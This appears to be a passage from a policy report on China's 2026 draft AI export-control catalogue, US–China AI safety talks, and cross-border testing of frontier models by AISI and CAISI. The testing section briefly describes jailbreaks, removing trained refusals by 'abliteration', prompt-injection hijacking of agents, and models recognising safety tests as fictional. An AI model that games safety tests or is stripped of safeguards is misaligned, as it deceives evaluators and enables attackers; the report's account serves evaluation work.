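The compute test uses the same threshold as the American rule of January 2025, 10²⁶ operations, and few Chinese models are likely to meet it. Many of the best are sparse, meaning they use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Under the American rule's formula, a model that used 100 billion parameters per token would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Alibaba model that a Singaporean government programme adapted for South-East Asian languages in 2025 was trained on 36 trillion, according to People's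 Daily.

The parameter test counts every parameter, whether or not the model uses it for a given token, so it covers large sparse models that the compute test misses. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), and would qualify on size alone. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters. But a developer could stay below the threshold by training a slightly smaller model, probably with little loss of ability.

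The ranking test is the hardest to predict because a model's place depends on which evaluation officials choose and whether they count each version of a competitor's model separately. A model could also need a licence in the week of its release but not three months later, after ten better ones have appeared. This is convenient for the ministry because the control keeps applying to the leading models without any revision of the list. BIS tried something similar in 2025 by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, but its wording hardly worked.

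The ranking test could hinder safety work by discouraging developers from publishing the evaluation results that help outsiders judge how capable a model is. A developer that enters its model in a public evaluation may earn the ranking that brings it under export control, while a competitor that publishes no results may not. The effect is probably small, since companies need good scores to attract customers.

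### A draft with one rule already in force

The public could comment until 15 November. Token Runner found no final list on the ministry's pages on 28 October, and none appears to have been published by early December. Until a final list takes effect, this announcement does not prohibit or restrict any of the 40 technologies.

One duty took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology in the annex has had to register with MOFCOM beforehand, and exports already under way are not exempt. The duty applies when a Chinese owner transfers the technology to a foreign party or licenses it for use abroad, and when the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they report the recipient, country, purpose and approximate price.

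Registration gives officials a record of who is sending what abroad before they decide how strict to be. It is not a licence, and the announcement does not provide for the ministry to refuse it. The record might still matter to a foreign institute that wanted to borrow a model quietly, because the Chinese government would know the institute's name and the purpose of the loan before the model left the country.

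At least two developers registered within a week. The trade site ChinaTechNews reports in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing. The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some of its models.

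Large open releases also continued. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the world's largest open model. It must therefore be at least as large as Kimi K3 and well over the two-trillion threshold. The article praised the release and did not mention export controls. By then, the draft had not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their biggest models. It is too early to tell whether the licences will, because no company has yet had to apply for one.

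### What stays free, and what gets an automatic licence

The exemption for hosted access covers only restricted models, according to the ministry's answers to journalists, which Xinhua published. A model trained on core data would be on the prohibited list, and the ministry did not say that companies may offer foreigners hosted access to such a model.

Technology that is already public would also stay outside the controls, while new open releases would get automatic licences. The same easier treatment would apply to several other activities:

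- joint research and development that uses resources abroad
- work on international standards
- computing centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad
- having chips manufactured abroad
- installing a restricted model abroad where the risk is fairly controllable, such as on the company's own cloud.

The ministry promises further "convenience and support" to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025 and wants to base in Shanghai. This would cover exports needed to build members' abilities, share technology and write rules together. The ministry does not say whether it means automatic licences, faster review or something else. An American institute would benefit only if the United States joined, which seems very unlikely. Some developing countries might therefore get restricted Chinese technology more easily than the governments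 with the most experience of testing frontier models.

The list of easier cases favors publication over private sharing. Moonshot can expect an automatic licence to publish the weights of a restricted model, but it may face a full review if it wants to share them with a single institute in London, even under a promise to keep them secure. The American rule of 2025 had the same oddity, since it controlled closed weights but not published ones. Favoring publication is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a public release lets anyone remove the safeguards, while sharing with one institute does not. It makes commercial sense, though, because open models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and Beijing wants to keep those users.

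### Why Beijing wants the controls

MOFCOM describes the revision as routine and says it is not aimed at any country, region or organisation. It defends the AI entries mainly on security grounds, arguing that tools that write malicious code by themselves could attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that a non-state group that got hold of them could harm China and everyone else. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also points out that the other major economies already have their own controls.

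This argument fits the cyber entries well. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, reports that Beijing is worried by the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos and that Chinese companies are trying to build their own versions. The US Commerce Department acted on the same fear in June. If Chinese companies succeed, their government will face the question that Lutnick faced, and it would already have an answer in the entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery.

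Security explains other entries less well. A harmless model would need a licence if it ranked in the top ten, while one ranked eleventh might not, even if it were very good at hacking. A foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its API. The provider could monitor hosted users and cut them off, but it could not do this for the open releases that the ministry proposes to license automatically.

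Chinese experts gave a more economic reason in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They said that China used to rely mainly on imported technology but now exports its own, so it has to update the catalogue to stop core technology from flowing out. They added that companies could still export restricted technologies lawfully. The economic reason accounts for the entries on chip design and computing clusters, which have more to do with keeping an industrial lead than with preventing accidents.

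Chinese scholars had also been asking for a better system. In one study, summarised by the consultancy Trivium and reposted on the website Personal Learnings, they call the management of the catalogue "weak". According to the summary, they want officials to decide which technologies to restrict by applying three tests modelled on American practice, partly because they think the West is trying to contain China. The ministry may not have used their work, but the study shows that pressure for reform came from inside China as well as from events abroad.

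Foreign observers tend to see the draft as a move against Washington. Token Runner presents it as China's answer to American chip controls, and Reuters treats it as part of the competition between the two countries. Wendy Cutler, the former American trade negotiator, thought it showed how fragile the trade truce was. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the draft shares with American rules, and the ministry's remark about other economies show that officials had studied those rules.

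The timing is weak evidence for retaliation, however. In 2020 the catalogue changed three weeks after Trump's order on TikTok, and from late 2023 to late 2025 China answered large American controls within days. This draft, by contrast, followed about four months of talks with companies and came less than a month after the presidents had met in Washington. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the two governments were then making progress on AI safety talks and on a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents. The draft also wouldn't hurt Americans much, since they could still use Chinese models online and download the open ones. It might be more useful as a bargaining chip, because Beijing could offer to soften the final list.

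Another motive for the registration rule seems to be keeping a hold on Chinese companies that want to leave. A change from a Chinese to a foreign owner or controller is one of the events that trigger registration, and this is roughly what happened with Manus. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes two specialists on how far the duty extends. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW, said it goes beyond ordinary technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and company deals. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that it applied immediately, even to exports already under way, but warned against reading export control as an export ban.

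Control over departing companies is the best-supported of these motives, because it explains the one rule that Beijing was unwilling to delay until after the consultation. The ministry may also be sincere in its stated worry about misuse, since it put the most dangerous cyber tools on the prohibited list, where no company can get a licence for them.

### Where a safety test would fall

The ministry did not mention safety testing, incident reporting or safety research in any of the exemptions it described. A foreign evaluator would have to qualify under an exemption written for something else.

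| Safety activity | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Testing a restricted model through an API | outside the controls |
| Studying weights that are already public | outside the controls |
| Testing an unreleased restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | automatic licence possible |
| Installing that model on a foreign institute's computers | ordinary licence, unless officials accept the work as joint research |
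| Developing shared test methods in an international standards body | automatic licence for restricted technology |
| Receiving a copy of a model trained on core data | prohibited |
| Receiving a method for making a model write self-changing malware | possibly prohibited |

API testing is the easiest case. The ministry asks only whether technology moves from China to another country, so a Chinese developer could probably also give an institute online access to a version without safeguards, as long as the weights stayed in China. The ministry does not discuss this. Relying on that omission would be odd for a model that is good at writing malicious code, because the evaluator would be asking the model for what the prohibited entry is meant to restrict.

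For closer study of a model, the clause on joint research is the most promising. A Chinese laboratory and a British institute that examined a model's internal workings together, on the institute's computers, would be using foreign resources for joint research in the ordinary sense of the words. An independent test fits the clause much less well, because the more independent the institute is of the developer, the harder it is to call the work joint. As a compromise, the developer could put the model on its own cloud in, say, Singapore and let the institute work there. But the developer could then see the institute's prompts, which some evaluators want to keep secret.

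Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability by building tools that get the most out of it, and under the cyber entries, a good tool for finding software flaws might count as restricted technology. If a Chinese laboratory discovered a technique that made many models produce self-changing malware, a foreign counterpart would want the details so that it could block the technique, but under the draft, sharing them might count as exporting a prohibited technology. The Chinese laboratory could presumably still send a warning that left out the method, and it could send the method itself if someone had already published it.

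The same draft would let companies exporting restricted biomedical technology get an automatic licence when a public health emergency or humanitarian relief requires it. There is no similar exemption for a government whose networks are under attack from a Chinese model, although the ministry says in the same set of answers that it wants to work with other countries on AI that spreads or escapes control.

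The American exemption for vulnerability disclosure and incident response, in entry 4E001, is a closer precedent. China would give up very little by including a similar exemption in the final catalogue, since it could limit the exemption to named institutes and to work on safety. Without one, a Chinese developer that wants to help a foreign tester would have to persuade an official that the test is joint research, or release the model publicly so that the tester can download it.

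## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

China published its draft catalogue three weeks after agreeing with the United States to hold talks on the risks of AI. BIS released its data-centre rule three days before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. If export controls stop governments from discussing safety, the effect should be visible in these talks as cancelled or delayed meetings or shorter agendas. The talks began under President Biden, so they can be compared with the controls of two administrations, though there have been only a handful of meetings.

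### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, a month after the United States had widened its export controls on chips. The delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

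China took part in the meeting despite new US trade restrictions. A week earlier, Commerce had revoked some of the licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Press reports said Commerce was also considering a control on exports of closed AI models, an idea that led to the January 2025 rule on model weights. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

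Before the meeting, an American official told reporters that Washington's technology controls were "not up for negotiation". China reported in its public summary of the meeting that it had protested sternly against American restrictions on its AI industry and had called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The United States did not mention the protest in its own statement and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China.

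Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement or specific project, but considers the two sides' ability to discuss the subject calmly a meaningful step. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) is harsher, saying that earlier dialogues "ended in failure". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the choice of attendees and want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. The meeting took place despite export controls, and the two sides spent part of it discussing them.

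### A suspension and a statement on nuclear weapons

On 17 July 2024, nine weeks after the Geneva talks on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China had suspended discussions with the United States about another round of nuclear arms control talks. The two governments had met in Washington in November 2023 for their first such talks in nearly five years. The ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. A month earlier, the United States had approved a sale of drones and missiles to Taiwan worth about $360 million. The State Department accused China of following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control because of other disputes.

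China did not suspend the AI dialogue. That same month, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI that the United States co-sponsored. In August, the two governments discussed a second round of talks when Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, but that round never took place.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly identical words. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI safety, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing it. The commitment has no means of verification, and neither country is known to have planned to let a machine decide on a launch, so both governments gave up little by making it. But it is the only specific limit on the use of AI that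 both have put in writing. BIS announced its next large package of chip controls 16 days after the meeting.

### Eighteen months without talks

The two governments held no official talks on AI risks between the Lima meeting and May 2026. Both imposed major new controls in that period, but the timing does not fit well with the controls having caused the gap. The second round of talks had not taken place in the six months before the December 2024 package of controls. And after the two sides suspended their newest controls following the Busan meeting in October 2025, the AI talks did not resume for more than six months.

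The change of government in Washington probably mattered more. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and his administration at first treated safety rules mainly as an obstacle to beating China. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* links the renewed interest to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent was warning that AI could help attackers carry out large-scale attacks on American banks.

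One episode during the gap suggests that export controls can endanger a meeting. On 10 October 2025, the day after China announced broad rare-earth export controls, Trump wrote that he had been due to meet Xi in South Korea but "now there seems to be no reason to do so". The two still met, and agreed to the trade truce.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

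The newsletter article quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda, and Beijing did not confirm his timetable.

By mid-July, eight weeks after the summit, the two governments had not met for the dialogue. Commerce had by then imposed and withdrawn its order on Anthropic's models, and MOFCOM was discussing export limits with Chinese AI companies. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would now take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Quartz (2026) noted that the US government was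 meanwhile considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

The fullest account of the preparations is a Reuters report of 4 September based on unnamed sources, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). The Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. They also planned to raise the alleged distillation of American models by Chinese companies. Chinese officials saw the talks as a major result for the coming summit. According to Scott Singer, a Carnegie Endowment researcher quoted in the report, they worried that the United States did too little to regulate its most advanced models.

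Chen's sources expected the two governments to hold their first meeting under Trump devoted only to AI in mid-September, while a Treasury spokesperson said the sides "may meet in October". In September, the two sides instead discussed AI during trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the 20th, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which mentions the AI discussion in a single sentence.

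Four days later the presidents met at the White House. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", probably a mild complaint about export controls. Trump spoke in favor of dialogue but not of new limits. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as intending to leave regulation "exactly where it is" and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as reporting "no specific new AI developments".

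Late the next day, however, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents. China published a matching text on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same. Each government promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House wanted the next exchange "by November 2026", and China wanted it in November.

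According to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But China's announcement calls it artificial intelligence throughout (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

MOFCOM's draft catalogue of 16 October had no visible effect on these plans. On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went further than the September texts, which did not mention testing.

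Trump and Xi met as planned on 19 November, despite the new data-centre rule. The meeting, their third of the year, lasted about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and reports that the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it. In China's readout, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention guardrails or attribute any remark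 about AI to Trump.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

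Taken literally, Bessent's version goes far beyond the Lima commitment, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. His version would also cover a drone choosing a target, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell whether the presidents made a commitment or merely agreed in conversation.

| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
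|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | written readout | written readout |
| Starting an AI dialogue, May 2026 | Bessent's remarks, not in the fact sheet | written announcement |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | fact sheet | written announcement |
| Exchanging ways to test models, November 2026 | Bessent's speech | not in the Shenzhen readout |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks | not in the Shenzhen readout |
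| Humans in military decisions that use AI, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | not in the Shenzhen readout |

It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as due on the 17th, and neither government appears to have announced it by early December. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may have counted that meeting as the round. Or they may have met without announcing it, or postponed the round.

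### The controls and the talks side by side

| Control | What happened next in the AI talks |
|---|---|
| October 2023: wider US chip rules | November 2023: Biden and Xi agree to hold talks |
| 7 May 2024: US revokes licences to supply Huawei | 14 May: Geneva meeting takes place, and China protests about controls |
| December 2024 and January 2025: US chip package and weights rule | no talks until 2026, but none had taken place since Geneva either |
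| 31 May and 12 June 2026: US chip guidance and order on Anthropic's models | talks that Bessent expected by mid-July slip to September |
| 5 August 2026: Chinese drone controls and countermeasures | 20 September: officials discuss AI at trade talks |
| 16 October 2026: China's draft catalogue | 10 November: Bessent adds testing to the expected agenda |
| 16 November 2026: US data-centre rule | 19 November: Trump and Xi discuss AI as planned, with no separate round announced by early December |

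The delay in the summer of 2026 is the postponement most likely to have been caused by export controls, but the evidence for this is weak. Only Bessent had given the earlier date, and the order on Anthropic's models hardly affected people in China. According to Chen, the agenda and participants were still changing in early September and Beijing had not decided who would lead its side, so ordinary disorganisation could explain the two-month delay.

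The missing November round is harder to judge. If it was delayed, the data-centre rule is one possible reason, but the leaders talked about AI three days after that rule came out.

Officials may have decided not to propose a joint test or an exchange of researchers because they expected the chip dispute to lead to a refusal, and neither the table nor any readout would show that. Still, no public record shows either government cancelling an AI meeting because of an export control, and the agenda Bessent described grew slightly in the same weeks that the controls expanded.

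### Why arms-control talks broke off

China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over Taiwan, which Beijing calls a core interest. It had suspended climate talks in August 2022 for the same reason, after Nancy Pelosi visited the island. The 2024 decision suggests that China is willing to stop talks on catastrophic risks to punish the United States for something else. China has also objected to chip controls for years, but it raised that objection during the Geneva meeting on AI rather than refusing to meet.

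China also had less to lose by leaving the arms-control talks. The United States had about 3,700 nuclear warheads and China probably had about 500, although it was building them faster. A country with a smaller arsenal has reason to keep the details secret, and Washington was asking for more openness. A senior State Department official said that by May 2024 Beijing had not answered US proposals from the previous November for reducing nuclear risks. The sale to Taiwan may therefore have given China a public reason to drop talks it no longer wanted.

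The AI talks suit Beijing much better. They present China as one of the world's two leading AI powers and give its officials a place to complain about export controls, and so far they have not required Beijing to reveal anything.

The two sets of talks differed less than it seems, because the AI dialogue did not meet again in 2024 either. The leaders stayed in contact, however, and made the Lima commitment four months after the suspension. China was evidently willing to make a statement about nuclear weapons while refusing to negotiate over them. It made another in Shenzhen, where Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia agreed to a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

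At the meeting where Xi raised AI safety, he also told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. A large arms sale to Taiwan would probably endanger the AI dialogue more than another chip rule would.

### Separate tracks, bargaining or low demands

The talks may have survived because both governments keep them separate from export controls. American officials stated this position publicly before Geneva. In 2026 Bessent led the AI talks and also pressed for the data-centre rule, so he evidently saw no contradiction between them.

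But the separation is only a matter of policy. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. In New York, Bessent and He Lifeng handled AI while also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths. One advantage is that both men have direct access to their presidents, but if the trade talks collapse, the officials responsible for AI will no longer be meeting.

Export controls might instead lead the two governments to negotiate. They did so in trade, where China's rare-earth export controls helped persuade Washington to suspend the affiliates rule. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted a calmer relationship in May partly to forestall new tariffs and export controls. This gives China a motive for holding summits, and AI was on the agenda of each one.

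Bargaining over export controls explains the AI talks themselves less well. In January 2026, when Washington was loosening its policy on H200 chips, the Chinese academic Zhao Hai called for the talks to be revived, and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks a month later. Some Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) say that Washington asked for the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead in AI. This account flatters China, and the American agenda, which emphasizes cyberattacks, fits better with a fear of the models themselves. If controls were the bargaining chip, one would expect an offer to relax one in return for a safety commitment, but neither government is known to have made such an offer.

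The evidence best supports the least encouraging explanation, which is that the talks survive because they require so little. The two governments have put in writing only an exchange of views, a warning channel and a sentence about nuclear weapons. None of this requires a company to hand over a model or a laboratory to explain its methods, so no one has yet needed an export licence to carry it out. Low demands alone do not guarantee that talks continue, since the arms-control meeting of November 2023 was only exploratory and China still refused to hold another. But because the demands are so low, it is not yet clear what would happen if a safety commitment conflicted with an export control.

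That could change if Bessent's exchange of testing methods goes ahead. Several Chinese experts quoted in the newsletter article want practical work of this kind. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises, but calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include incident reports and methods for evaluating models, provided both sides share them equally and China does not have to accept rules written by the United States. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, which is in effect an argument about export controls.

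MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This is sensible advice for keeping the talks going, because Geneva showed how easily a complaint about controls can take up time meant for safety. But a safety exemption is itself a change to export controls. If the two governments never discuss controls in the dialogue, the officials who learn which tests and warnings a licence requirement would block will have no chance to agree on an exemption for them.

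## Testing models across borders

Bessent wants the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. Testers also need access to the models, and in September 2026 Britain's AISI reportedly lost early access to new American ones, though no export control was involved.

### The September request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model that week. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*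 that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, which made it sound like the company's own choice.

Another explanation appeared two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. According to the Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the US came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been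 the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and a head start gives agencies time to repair them. The claim about a standing policy is harder to check. AISI tested Fable 5 before its release in June, and Astra around its release in September. Both tests fit such a policy only if American agencies had finished their own tests first.

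On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK".

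Much of the episode remains unconfirmed:

- Nobody has published the text of the request.
- It is unclear whether the request already applied when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, three weeks before Politico's story.
- Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the companies had released all three on 22 September, so AISI could at least use the public versions.
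- The reversal rests on the Telegraph's report, and neither company appears to have announced that AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

The request was informal, not an export control. It required no licence and carried no penalty, and either company could lawfully have refused. Anthropic had a strong reason to comply, since Commerce had shut down two of its models in June. A safety exemption in the export rules would have protected AISI in June but not in September, because there was no rule to exempt it from. A foreign institute also cannot appeal against an informal request, but such a request is easy to withdraw, and this one seems to have lasted only a few weeks.

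### What each level of access shows

AISI lost only time on models that were generally released, since it could test the public versions later, but Mythos 5.1 had no public version. Testers in rival countries also have to worry about how much of a model they can see. There are roughly four levels of access, and at each one testers can find some faults that they couldn't see at the level before.

| Access | What a tester can find | US testers, Chinese models | Chinese testers, US models |
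|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | what the public version will do and what it refuses | yes | restricted by the companies |
| Hosted, with reasoning visible | whether the model suspects a test, and why it acted as it did | often | rarely more than a summary |
| Safeguards removed | the most the model could do for an attacker | yes, with the weights | no known case |
| Full weights | internal workings, effects of retraining, results the developer cannot influence | yes, for open-weight models | only for open-weight models |

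Hosted access is enough to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so any customer could run such a test. For its July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), CAISI used 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It gave the model each request first on its own and then with a public jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past the safeguards.

Visible reasoning also helps testers see when a model identifies a scenario as fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A tester who saw only the final answer might have taken good behaviour at face value. According to Chow, Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, so testers will need to see the reasoning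 more than they used to.

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they may also add separate classifiers, like those on Fable 5. To measure the maximum capabilities of American models, CAISI gets the developers to switch off the classifiers, but the trained refusals stay in place. Someone with the weights can remove those too, for instance by "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits it out of the model.

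Testers who have a model's weights can also keep their questions private. CAISI's software test PortBench is useful partly because it isn't public, so no developer can train a model on the answers. If CAISI ran the test through a Chinese company's API, it would be sending the questions to that company.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

American testers have the full weights of most leading Chinese models because the companies publish them. CAISI began with an assessment of DeepSeek in 2025. It had published four more in 2026 by September, one of them jointly with AISI.

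| Model | Published in 2026 | State of the weights | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May | public | about eight months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July | public | level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | 23 July | not yet public | well below the best US models at hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September | public | most cyber-capable open-weight model |

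For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before seeing the results. It then combined the scores with a method from school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

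pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this to all the results at once gives every model a single ability score, even if some models skipped some tasks.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model with a similar score and found GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

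According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models that were only two months old. Both comparisons can be accurate, because the gap depends heavily on the test. On one high-school mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, they scored 44 and 78. Mathematics tests on which every good model gets nearly full marks cannot show much of a gap, and developers can choose which results to publish.

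The most detailed account of how CAISI works is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers without contacting Z.ai's service. To check their set-up, they reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, apparently because nothing in them sounded criminal. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks, in which an attacker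 hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read.

CAISI's method has limits, most of which its report acknowledges. CAISI compared American models behind their full public safeguards with a copy of GLM-5.2 that had no added filters, although Z.ai's own service may have some. The comparison is fair for an attacker who downloads the model, but less so for someone using Z.ai's website. CAISI also left the trained refusals in place in every model, so it measured how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. The biology test scored how willing a model was to answer and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. Scores also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 got 21 per cent on ExploitBench in this report and 24 per cent in the joint assessment published six days later.

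The main advantage of public weights is that others can check test results. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter on AI research, that AISI ran its own 70 narrow hacking tests and found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI had already matched GLM-5.2 with the same Claude model. Neither government needed Z.ai's help or consent to run its tests.

### One model, four outside testers

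Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how much scrutiny an open release can attract. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September.

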